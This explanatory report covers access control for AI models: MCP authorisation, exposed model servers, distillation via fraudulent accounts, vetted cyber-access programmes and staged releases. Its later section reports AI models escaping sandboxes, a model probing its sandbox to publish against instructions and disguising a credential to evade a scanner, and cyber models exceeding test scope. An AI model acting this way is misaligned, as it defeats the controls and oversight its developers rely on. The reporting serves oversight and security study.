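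OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted customers more help with cybersecurity work, grants permission for specific projects and models. An owner of the customer's organisation must switch on access for a named project; owning only the project isn't enough. The customer's program must then use a key from that project, the exact name of an approved model and a setting that requests the additional access. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without the setting gets the standard safeguards. This default is sensible because forgetting the setting leaves the stricter safeguards in place. Changes to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to reach the endpoint, so an administrator who withdraws access in an emergency should also revoke the key.

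A hospital can't rely on its supplier to enforce rules about wards and patients, because the supplier doesn't have that information. It can run its own gateway, a program that every request must pass through on the way to the model. The following policy applies the conditions in the invented record for the discharge assistant:

```
for each request:
    find the caller from the credential
    if the credential is missing, expired or for another service:
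        log the refusal and return 401

    allow the request only if all of these are true:
        the project is "discharge-production"
        the caller's role is "ward doctor"
        the caller's ward is one of the four approved wards
        the patient has stayed 14 days or fewer
        the model is "summary-2026-08"
        the manifest hash of the running system matches the record
        today is on or before 31 March 2027
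        every tool is on the approved read-only list
    otherwise:
        log the refusal and return 403

    if the caller has made 40 requests today:
        log the refusal and return 429

    send the request to the model
    block any draft without an allergy section
    log the account, model, tools and outcome
```

The policy refuses anything it doesn't explicitly allow. If the supplier releases "summary-2026-11" and an engineer puts that name in the program, the gateway returns 403 until someone approves the new version. The exact name matters because, if the hospital requested "summary-latest", the supplier could replace the model and every request would still pass.

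The gateway should look up the doctor's ward and the patient's length of stay in the hospital's own records. If it accepted these facts from the request, a faulty or malicious program could gain access by sending false values that pass the check.

### One account, thousands of users

Suppose a company's writing app has 5,000 users but one account with its model provider. If one user asks for help with fraud and uses the app about as much as everyone else, that person produces about 0.02% of the account's traffic. The provider can block the account, but this would also cut off the other 4,999 users.

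The company therefore has to do much of the endpoint's work itself. It needs to authenticate its own users, set a limit for each of them and keep logs that link each request to a user. It also has to keep the provider's API key on its own server, because anyone who takes apart a phone app could extract a key stored inside it and use the model without the company's limits or filters.

The company can also send the provider a random code for each user that stays the same across requests. If one code accounts for most of the suspicious requests, the provider can ask the company to block it without learning the user's name. This depends on the company's honesty, because a dishonest company could spread one person's requests over many codes.

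A product can also mix up its users. A server may give each unfinished task a reference number so that the user can return to it later. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns developers not to treat possession of such a number as authentication. A server that does so might give a patient's half-finished letter to anyone who guessed the number. The server can prevent this by storing the number with the verified user's identity and rejecting it when anyone else presents it.

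### Agents that act for a user

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software, often needs access to a person's calendar, files or email. OAuth lets the person approve a narrower set of actions than the agent could take with their password, which would give it all of that person's rights with no easy way to limit them.

Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its current rules date from 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026) describes that version as current in September. In MCP's terms, the client is the software that works for the agent, and the server provides a tool or a set of data. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to arrange a follow-up appointment:

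1. The agent's client contacts the calendar server without a token. The server returns 401, with directions to an authorisation server and the scope the client needs, such as reading the calendar.
2. The client creates a random secret, keeps it and opens the doctor's browser with a coded version of it. The doctor signs in and approves the access.
3. The browser returns a one-time code. The client exchanges this code, together with the original secret, for a token. Someone who intercepts only the code can't complete the exchange.
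4. The client sends the token with every request to the calendar server.
5. When the agent tries to create an appointment, the server returns 403 and names the missing permission. The client can then ask the doctor to approve it.

The last step lets an agent begin with few rights and ask for more only when a task requires them. But each request interrupts the user, and a doctor who has already seen ten in a morning may approve the eleventh without reading it. Under MCP, servers should request all the permissions for an operation together, which reduces the interruptions.

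When a client requests a token, it must name the server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for other services. Without these rules, a malicious calendar server could use the doctor's token to open the doctor's files elsewhere. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that many developers still omit both measures, although the requirement to name the server dates from June 2025.

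MCP also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. If the calendar server needs to send an email, it must obtain a separate token for the email service. Otherwise the email service could log the request under the wrong program, and investigators would have trouble working out what happened. Passing tokens along can also let a client avoid limits the server in the middle would have applied.

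A server that connects many agents to the same outside service can put users at risk if it uses one fixed identity for all of them. The outside service may have a record of a user's earlier consent and skip the consent prompt when a different, malicious client appears. The attacker then gets access that the user never approved. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted program misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. MCP addresses it by having the server record consent separately for each client and show the user the client's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the result.

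The July 2026 rules mostly tighten how clients and servers identify each other. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must now check the authorisation server's name, when the server supplies it, before exchanging a code. This stops a malicious authorisation server from tricking the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The project is also phasing out a method of automatic client registration. Under the preferred replacement, a client identifies itself through a document at a web address. This links the client to a domain name but gives less protection for programs on a user's computer, where one program can impersonate another.

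Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP arrangement involves more than a user and an application, and may cross organisational boundaries. Each connection therefore needs its own check. But MCP makes authorisation optional, so a buyer can't assume that a product authenticates anyone just because it supports MCP.

Even a valid token shows only that the user approved a kind of action. If the doctor lets an agent change the calendar, the token covers both booking one appointment and deleting all of them. An email might contain text that tricks the agent into doing something the doctor never wanted, and the calendar server would still receive a valid token.

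A separate confirmation is better protection for actions that people can't easily undo. The new version of MCP lets a server pause an operation to ask the user a question. In the announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives the example of a query that would delete data. The confirmation is useful only if it describes the particular action and the agent can't answer for the user.

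### Model servers that anyone can reach

Organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines have to set up the endpoint's access checks themselves, and some set up none. Ollama is a popular free program for running language models. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

*Silent Brothers* reports a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the hosts were in China.

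The total is much larger than the number of servers available on a typical day. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. This group is the better measure of lasting risk, because an attacker needs a server that stays online. If the scan identified hosts by network address, it may have counted some home computers more than once, since internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

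More than 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools. SentinelLABS considers exposed tools combined with weak authentication the most serious risk, because a stranger might do more than generate text at the owner's expense. For example, a server connected to company documents could reveal them in reply to an ordinary question. However, the advertised ability shows that the software supports tools, which is weak evidence that the owner has connected anything valuable. The scan also can't establish how many strangers used these servers or how much harm they did.

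In a separate count, reported in *Ollama Drama*, Censys found about 10,600 exposed Ollama servers and sent each two harmless questions. About 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. The others may have been switched off, overloaded or protected in some way, so a server that didn't answer isn't necessarily safe.

The owners can often fix the problem easily, by restoring the default setting or by putting a gateway that requires a credential in front of the server. Finding the owners is harder. The SentinelLABS study could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and many others were on home or telecom networks, where no cloud company can switch off a dangerous server.

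### Valid accounts used to copy a model

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. Developers often use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's terms bar competitors from distilling Claude, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

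Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate developer could easily reach. A quota on each account would therefore have done little to stop the copying unless it also restricted many honest customers.

Many of the individual requests looked harmless too. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic then used network addresses, other technical data and information from industry partners to link each campaign to a company.

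The companies allegedly gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic blocked an account, the reseller replaced it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the copying from the resellers' other business, which makes the counts less certain.

The figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accuses, and used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports. Fortune (2026) presented the account as an allegation, and TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of its report. The counts are reasonable evidence that Anthropic found a large, coordinated operation, but they can't show how many similar accounts it missed or how much the copied answers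 improved anyone's model.

Anthropic's access checks had accepted all of these accounts because each caller presented a working credential. Authentication proves that a caller controls a credential, but not who the caller is or what they intend to do. Anthropic responded partly by strengthening identity verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to create fraudulent accounts. It also built tools to detect coordinated behaviour, since a customer with a genuine name and address may still be collecting answers to train a rival model.

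## Who is given access to restricted capabilities, and how are they vetted?

Some developers now release a model to the public with strict safeguards and give vetted users the same model, or nearly the same one, with fewer. These trusted access programmes are most developed in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help.

### Why the wording of a request may not be enough

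SQ Magazine uses the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break in. The request could come from the code's owner, who wants to repair the flaws, or from a thief who has copied the code and wants to plan an attack. Defenders also need exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in, although a request for one looks more suspicious. A working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, and running it again after the repair shows whether the repair worked.

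A model can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a defender with permission to test the system or from an attacker, because anyone can type "this is my server". If the provider refuses every such request, defenders are left with weaker tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Vetting gives the provider evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, where they work and which systems they may test.

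### Promote, manage or deny by default

In 2025, researchers proposed differential access, a general strategy of shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The strategy has three degrees of restriction, and a developer applies a stricter one as the capability becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
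| Promote access | Low risk, such as those that freely available models already have | Everyone, with subsidies or other help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted defenders, with more access for those the developer trusts more |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state's hackers | A select few, under continuous monitoring |

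The choice of who gets access also depends on how securely a defender can handle the tool and how many other people rely on that defender. A company that makes an operating system scores highly on both. A water utility is just as important to its customers but may have nobody who can use a dangerous tool safely. Under "deny by default", the model's operator could test the utility's defences itself and hand over the findings. The utility would benefit without holding a login that an attacker could steal.

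The disadvantages of strict limits grow over time. Rival developers and foreign governments may build similar models or steal one, and organisations that never had such a tool would then face attackers who have one.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI began its programme on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for whole teams, and invited researchers could apply for more permissive models. According to the software developer Willison (2026), individuals submitted a photo of a government identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processed.

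In April, OpenAI added further access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained for security work and less likely to refuse such requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but only the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May.

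By August the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and had two main tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, who review code, analyse malicious software or investigate break-ins. Daybreak Red is for teams that develop exploits or simulate attacks, and includes models specially trained for that work.

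OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. The specialised models available through Red responded to far more, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at 57.3% and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, at 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed the filters around the model but not the refusals the model had learned in training. The test provides little evidence about the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for. It also measures willingness to respond, so the 95% isn't a success rate for the exploits.

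The present rules depend on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI lists them as follows.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
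| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

An individual researcher with Blue approval can still face the same safeguards as the public on the newest general models. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, which is open only to approved businesses.

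### What an applicant has to do

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme, have an eligible paid plan and pass identity verification. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's identity at sign-in with a secret it never releases. During registration, the key must send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can check what kind of device it is. A passkey (a sign-in secret that replaces a password) on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. In August, OpenAI announced that this rule would apply from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

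The key helps ensure that the person who signs in is the person OpenAI vetted. Without it, an attacker could trick an approved researcher into revealing a password and then use the researcher's access. Users who remove their last qualifying key can lose access, and must then repeat identity verification and wait for a new review.

Organisations go through a different process, in which an administrator submits the application and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, the work it plans and the account it will use. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. The organisation may use Daybreak only internally, on systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. It can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers, because OpenAI would then be serving people it had never vetted.

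After approval, the organisation still has to turn on access for particular staff or projects, and each API request has to set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. Choosing `daybreak_red` doesn't switch the request to a Cyber model. In Codex, users turn on a setting that is off by default. An engineer approved for security tests can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards for everything else.

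Vetting can also fail because of faults in the company's own systems. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. Some of those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The Linux exploits give an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. OpenAI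 supplied these figures, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited.

OpenAI gave early access to security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions match the user's authorisation and limits requests that could severely damage essential services, so even approved customers can have requests refused.

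An AI model can exceed its instructions even when the customer using it has been vetted. An honest tester may ask an AI agent to examine one server and find that it has also attacked the next one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, it exceeded that scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At the 0.07% rate, about seven violations would still be expected in 10,000 similar runs.

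### Anthropic, Google and biology

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Amazon and Cisco. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

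Anthropic then released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for approved users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around them without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic still suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Releasing two versions let Anthropic accept more mistaken refusals for the public, because approved defenders could use Mythos instead.

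OpenAI presented its programme as the more open one. Willison doubted in April that the difference was large, since the best tools still required a separate application. His doubt now looks justified for the most capable models, because GPT-6 Cyber also began with a few selected customers. OpenAI's programme is more open at the lower level, where individual researchers can apply for Blue without an employer.

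Google's Fairwind Program similarly gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon, the company's most advanced model, without the cybersecurity restrictions. Shao reports that Google had previously emphasised a cheaper, lighter model that could scan large amounts of code repeatedly.

In biology, the exemptions for trusted users in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy serve the same purpose. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 also announced a special access programme for vetted customers in life sciences and biodefence. A biology programme has less room for error because a software company can often fix a flaw for every user within days, but nobody can do that for a dangerous virus. The developer would also want to know more than an applicant's name and employer, including whether the laboratory is equipped and authorised to do the work safely.

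### How sure is the provider of who someone is?

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), define three identity assurance levels. At level 1, the organisation checks basic details, such as a name and date of birth, against a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous check that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. Level 3 adds an on-site session with a trained staff member, and the organisation collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

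A higher level of identity checking makes it harder to use a stolen or invented identity. It is much less effective against a criminal who applies under their own name, particularly one with a real job in security. Even a level 3 check can't establish what someone intends to do, so a provider also has to check the purpose of the work and monitor how people use the model once they have access.

NIST rates sign-in security on a separate scale from identity checks, and the highest level requires a device whose private key cannot be exported. OpenAI's hardware keys address sign-in security.

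### What a screening check costs

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 2% of the other 99,900. The provider therefore admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 2,088 people, of whom 1,998 (about 96%) are legitimate. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that an applicant is malicious.

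Suppose a stricter check catches 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate ones. Admitted attackers fall to one, while refused legitimate users rise to 9,990. For each additional attacker kept out, 888 more legitimate users are refused. That may be justified for a model that could help one person shut down a power grid, but not for a tool that explains suspicious emails.

Tiered access can improve the trade-off between stopping attackers and rejecting legitimate users. The provider could apply the first check to everyone and a second only to people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose 5,000 of the people who pass the first check apply for the upper tier, including all ten attackers, and the second check catches nine of the ten but wrongly rejects 10% of the legitimate applicants.

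| Procedure | Attackers admitted | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check for everyone | 10 | 1,998 |
| Strict check for everyone | 1 | 9,990 |
| Ordinary check, then a second check for the upper tier | 10 to the lower tier, 1 of them also to the upper | 1,998 from the lower tier, 499 more from the upper |

A second check is useful only if it can find attackers that the first one missed. If both rely on the same passport, a good forgery will pass both. Calling the applicant's employer or reviewing the applicant's published security work would add more than examining the passport again.

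Repeated attempts weaken these checks just as they weaken a model's refusals. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of passing on each try has a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. A provider therefore needs to recognise returning applicants and limit their attempts, although this also limits honest people whose first attempt failed because of a blurred photo.

Appeals create the same tension. If staff reviewed all 2,088 refusals and decided correctly nine times in ten, they would restore access to about 1,798 legitimate users but also admit nine more attackers, nearly doubling the total to 19. OpenAI doesn't let its support staff override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This makes the system harder to manipulate, but a legitimate researcher may never learn why verification failed.

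The most uncertain number in the example is the 100 malicious applicants, because a provider can count the people it refuses but doesn't know how many attackers it has admitted unless it catches them later.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says they belonged to a private Discord group. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models. The group used that member's credentials, along with information from a data leak at the recruitment start-up Mercor.

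TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that the leaked details and knowledge of how Anthropic had named earlier models helped the group guess the model's online address. The group reportedly kept using Mythos regularly for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's account is based on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that supplier's environment.

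If the account is right, a better identity check would probably not have helped, because the contractor was a real person with a legitimate reason to have access. Access had also depended partly on knowing the model's address, but an endpoint should refuse an unapproved account even if the caller knows the address. A list of approved network addresses can stop someone who uses a stolen credential from home, but not someone who works through a supplier on the list.

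Anthropic was also lucky that the group's use was harmless. With about 40 approved organisations, thousands of employees and contractors may have access to a model, and the developer has personally vetted few of them. A contract should therefore require each organisation to name its users, report departures promptly and give the developer enough information to detect unauthorised users.

### Do small and foreign defenders lose out?

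Large companies can employ someone to complete applications and maintain approved networks, but many volunteers who look after widely used free software can't. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives defenders a useful head start, but argues that it leaves independent maintainers to deal with flaws found by other people's automated tools. They may get hundreds of reports without having the same tools to check them.

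OpenAI has responded partly by doing the work itself. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that the company is using a significant amount of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free. The Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws, which is far more than most volunteers could afford. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI sent proposed repairs with the 304 critical findings it disclosed. The chosen projects benefit substantially, but OpenAI decides which projects to help.

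Some researchers also complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The low completion rate under Blue gives this complaint some support, although an open model may be much less capable. OpenAI has widened early testing of Astra for defensive work and is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Subsidies alone aren't enough for a small water company, which also needs somebody who can understand and act on the results.

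Access can also depend on nationality. OpenAI has promised Blue approval, at half the usual price, to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States. Defenders elsewhere have less certainty. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while Cisco and Dragos kept access to the earlier preview. The US authorised limited access to Mythos 5 later that month. A foreign hospital that relies on such a model for cyber defence therefore needs a plan for losing access suddenly.

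### What the provider learns about its users

Vetting leaves the provider holding identity documents, and monitoring can expose even more sensitive material. A bank that asks a model to examine its payment system may reveal a flaw it hasn't repaired. An attacker who broke into the provider's logs could find many such flaws in one place.

OpenAI says its systems can analyse what users send to the model without showing it to staff, discard it afterwards and keep only narrow signals about abuse. Daybreak customers can also opt out of having their data used for training. These measures would reduce the danger considerably, though customers have to trust OpenAI's description of them. They also make abuse harder to investigate. If an attacker spreads a project over several weeks, staff may be unable to reconstruct what happened from the brief signals that were kept. OpenAI's answer doesn't cover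 identity documents, so it doesn't settle how long anyone should keep a photo of a passport.

### Should companies choose whom to protect?

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, it effectively decided which organisations would get the first chance to find flaws in their own systems. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, objected that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But OpenAI also selected the first users of GPT-6 Cyber, and it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, as well as their identity and risk.

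Some selection is hard to avoid, because staff can vet only so many people at once. Starting with companies such as Mozilla also makes sense, because their repairs protect everyone who uses their software. But AI developers now sell security products themselves, so a developer may have to decide whether a competing security firm gets its best model. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity this year, nearly double last year's figure.

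OpenAI says access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. A developer could publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses, by country and type of organisation, and how long each decision takes, so that outsiders can judge whether it applies that principle fairly. An independent reviewer could examine refusals that involve the developer's competitors. Neither step would reveal enough about the individual checks to help an attacker pass them.

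## How is access widened in stages, and how is a release withdrawn?

A developer's own staff usually get a new model first. This internal deployment is already a release, because the model leaves its test environment and starts working with real files and accounts, and often the internet.

### Why internal use needs its own decision

Unlike most unfinished products, an AI model can endanger strangers even when only its developer uses it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares a failure during internal use to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on "people who weren't even passengers". In July 2026, for example, models that the public couldn't use broke into Hugging Face's systems.

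Internal users may also have access to a more dangerous model than any customer does, because researchers often work with versions that lack the public safeguards. A malicious employee could misuse one. Developers also use their models to write the code behind later models, so a badly behaved model could quietly spoil experiments and mislead the people building its successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

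Companies have differed on how much evidence they want before broad internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after it. One answer was "before", another was "after", and a third was that outside tests for certain dangers, including cyberattacks, had come first. If the tests come afterwards, employees and anyone their tools can reach are exposed to a model that no outsider has examined.

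OpenAI's Preparedness Framework closes part of this gap. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the company can't avoid its strictest duties by keeping the model internal.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in the life of a model, with a safety review before each move.

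| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | More of the internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems | The model's good behaviour, controls in the surrounding system, live monitoring |
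| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Whatever the customer connects, such as files on a laptop | Good behaviour and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Each review assesses whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access. During research, OpenAI runs models in sandboxes (environments with restricted permissions) and disconnects the whole computer cluster from the internet. It also tests for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to escape.

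The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that, during internal deployment, OpenAI focuses on data leaks, messages to unauthorised destinations and attempts to get around security limits.

These stages protect people only if a model stays in the stage it has reached. On 20 September 2026, a research model used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. This gave it some of the reach of a deployed model without passing the deployment review. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

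### The model that OpenAI took away from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most detailed public account of a withdrawn internal release. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored how they used it.

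In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, as part of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions, which were to submit on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox and then used it to publish the result. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but if the information had been secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

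In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so. A control that approves actions one at a time can miss a plan like this, because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to forget them during long tasks. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed the actions. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

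OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known failures, but because OpenAI designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, it is weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also gave no numbers. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated the miss as low-severity because of the timeout, it credited the safeguards with a lucky outcome.

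The monitor also lets the user make the final decision. This is sensible when an alarm is false, but a researcher who has waited two days for a result has a strong reason to press "continue".

### How a staged rollout works

A provider can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by releasing a model or product to a few outside users first. Suppose a large bank wants to replace the model behind a chatbot that receives a million requests a day.

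The bank can begin with shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of real requests but customers see only the old version's answers. Engineers must disconnect the new version from real tools, or it might make every payment a second time. Shadow running becomes less realistic as a conversation continues, because the customer is replying to the old version's answers.

OpenAI described a related method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. According to AI Brief (2026), it used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how new models would behave after launch, and it simulated the tools so that the models did not act on live systems. The median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a prediction of 10 faults per 100,000 conversations would mean a true number of about 7 or 15. Half the errors were larger, but the method is accurate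 enough to identify common problems before launch.

After shadow running, the bank gives the new version to a small share of customers and compares their results with those of similar customers on the old one. It should assign whole accounts to a version, so that nobody's chatbot changes halfway through a conversation. It then holds the share steady before expanding, because some problems take days to appear. A customer may discover a wrong answer about a fee only when the next statement arrives. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days, before staff had recognised that it flattered users.

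The bank's plan might look like this:

| Step | Minimum hold | Condition for the next step | Who may advance it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 3 days | No invented balances in 2,000 checked answers | Lead engineer |
| 1% of customers | 3 days | No serious error; complaints and transfers to human staff within set limits | Engineer on duty, if every limit is met |
| 10% of customers | 7 days | Error rate no worse than the old version's by more than a set margin | Head of customer service |
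| All customers | Old version kept ready for 30 days | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The person who approved the release should set these limits before the rollout begins. An engineer can carry out a step that requires no judgment, but if a limit is missed, the decision should go back to the approver. Monitoring continues after the last step, and OpenAI uses post-release monitoring and incident investigations as part of the evidence for its risk assessments.

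### What a small share of traffic can reveal

The formula for clean tests also gives the chance that a fault appears during a rollout. If each request independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after 10,000 requests and 95% after 30,000. With 1% of the bank's traffic, the new version receives 10,000 requests a day, so the fault has a 95% chance of appearing during the three-day hold.

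A smaller organisation has to wait much longer. A hospital that produces 20,000 discharge summaries a year would need a year and a half to reach 30,000. It can't expect a staged rollout to expose rare faults, so it has to rely more on testing difficult cases and on doctors checking the drafts.

A fault can also appear without anyone noticing. If the bank's staff check a random 1% of the 30,000 answers, they read 300 and have only about a 3% chance of seeing a fault. Customers may not notice either, because a wrong interest rate looks as convincing as a right one. If only one affected customer in 100 complains, the bank would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of at least one complaint. Software can check every answer, but only for faults that someone has already defined.

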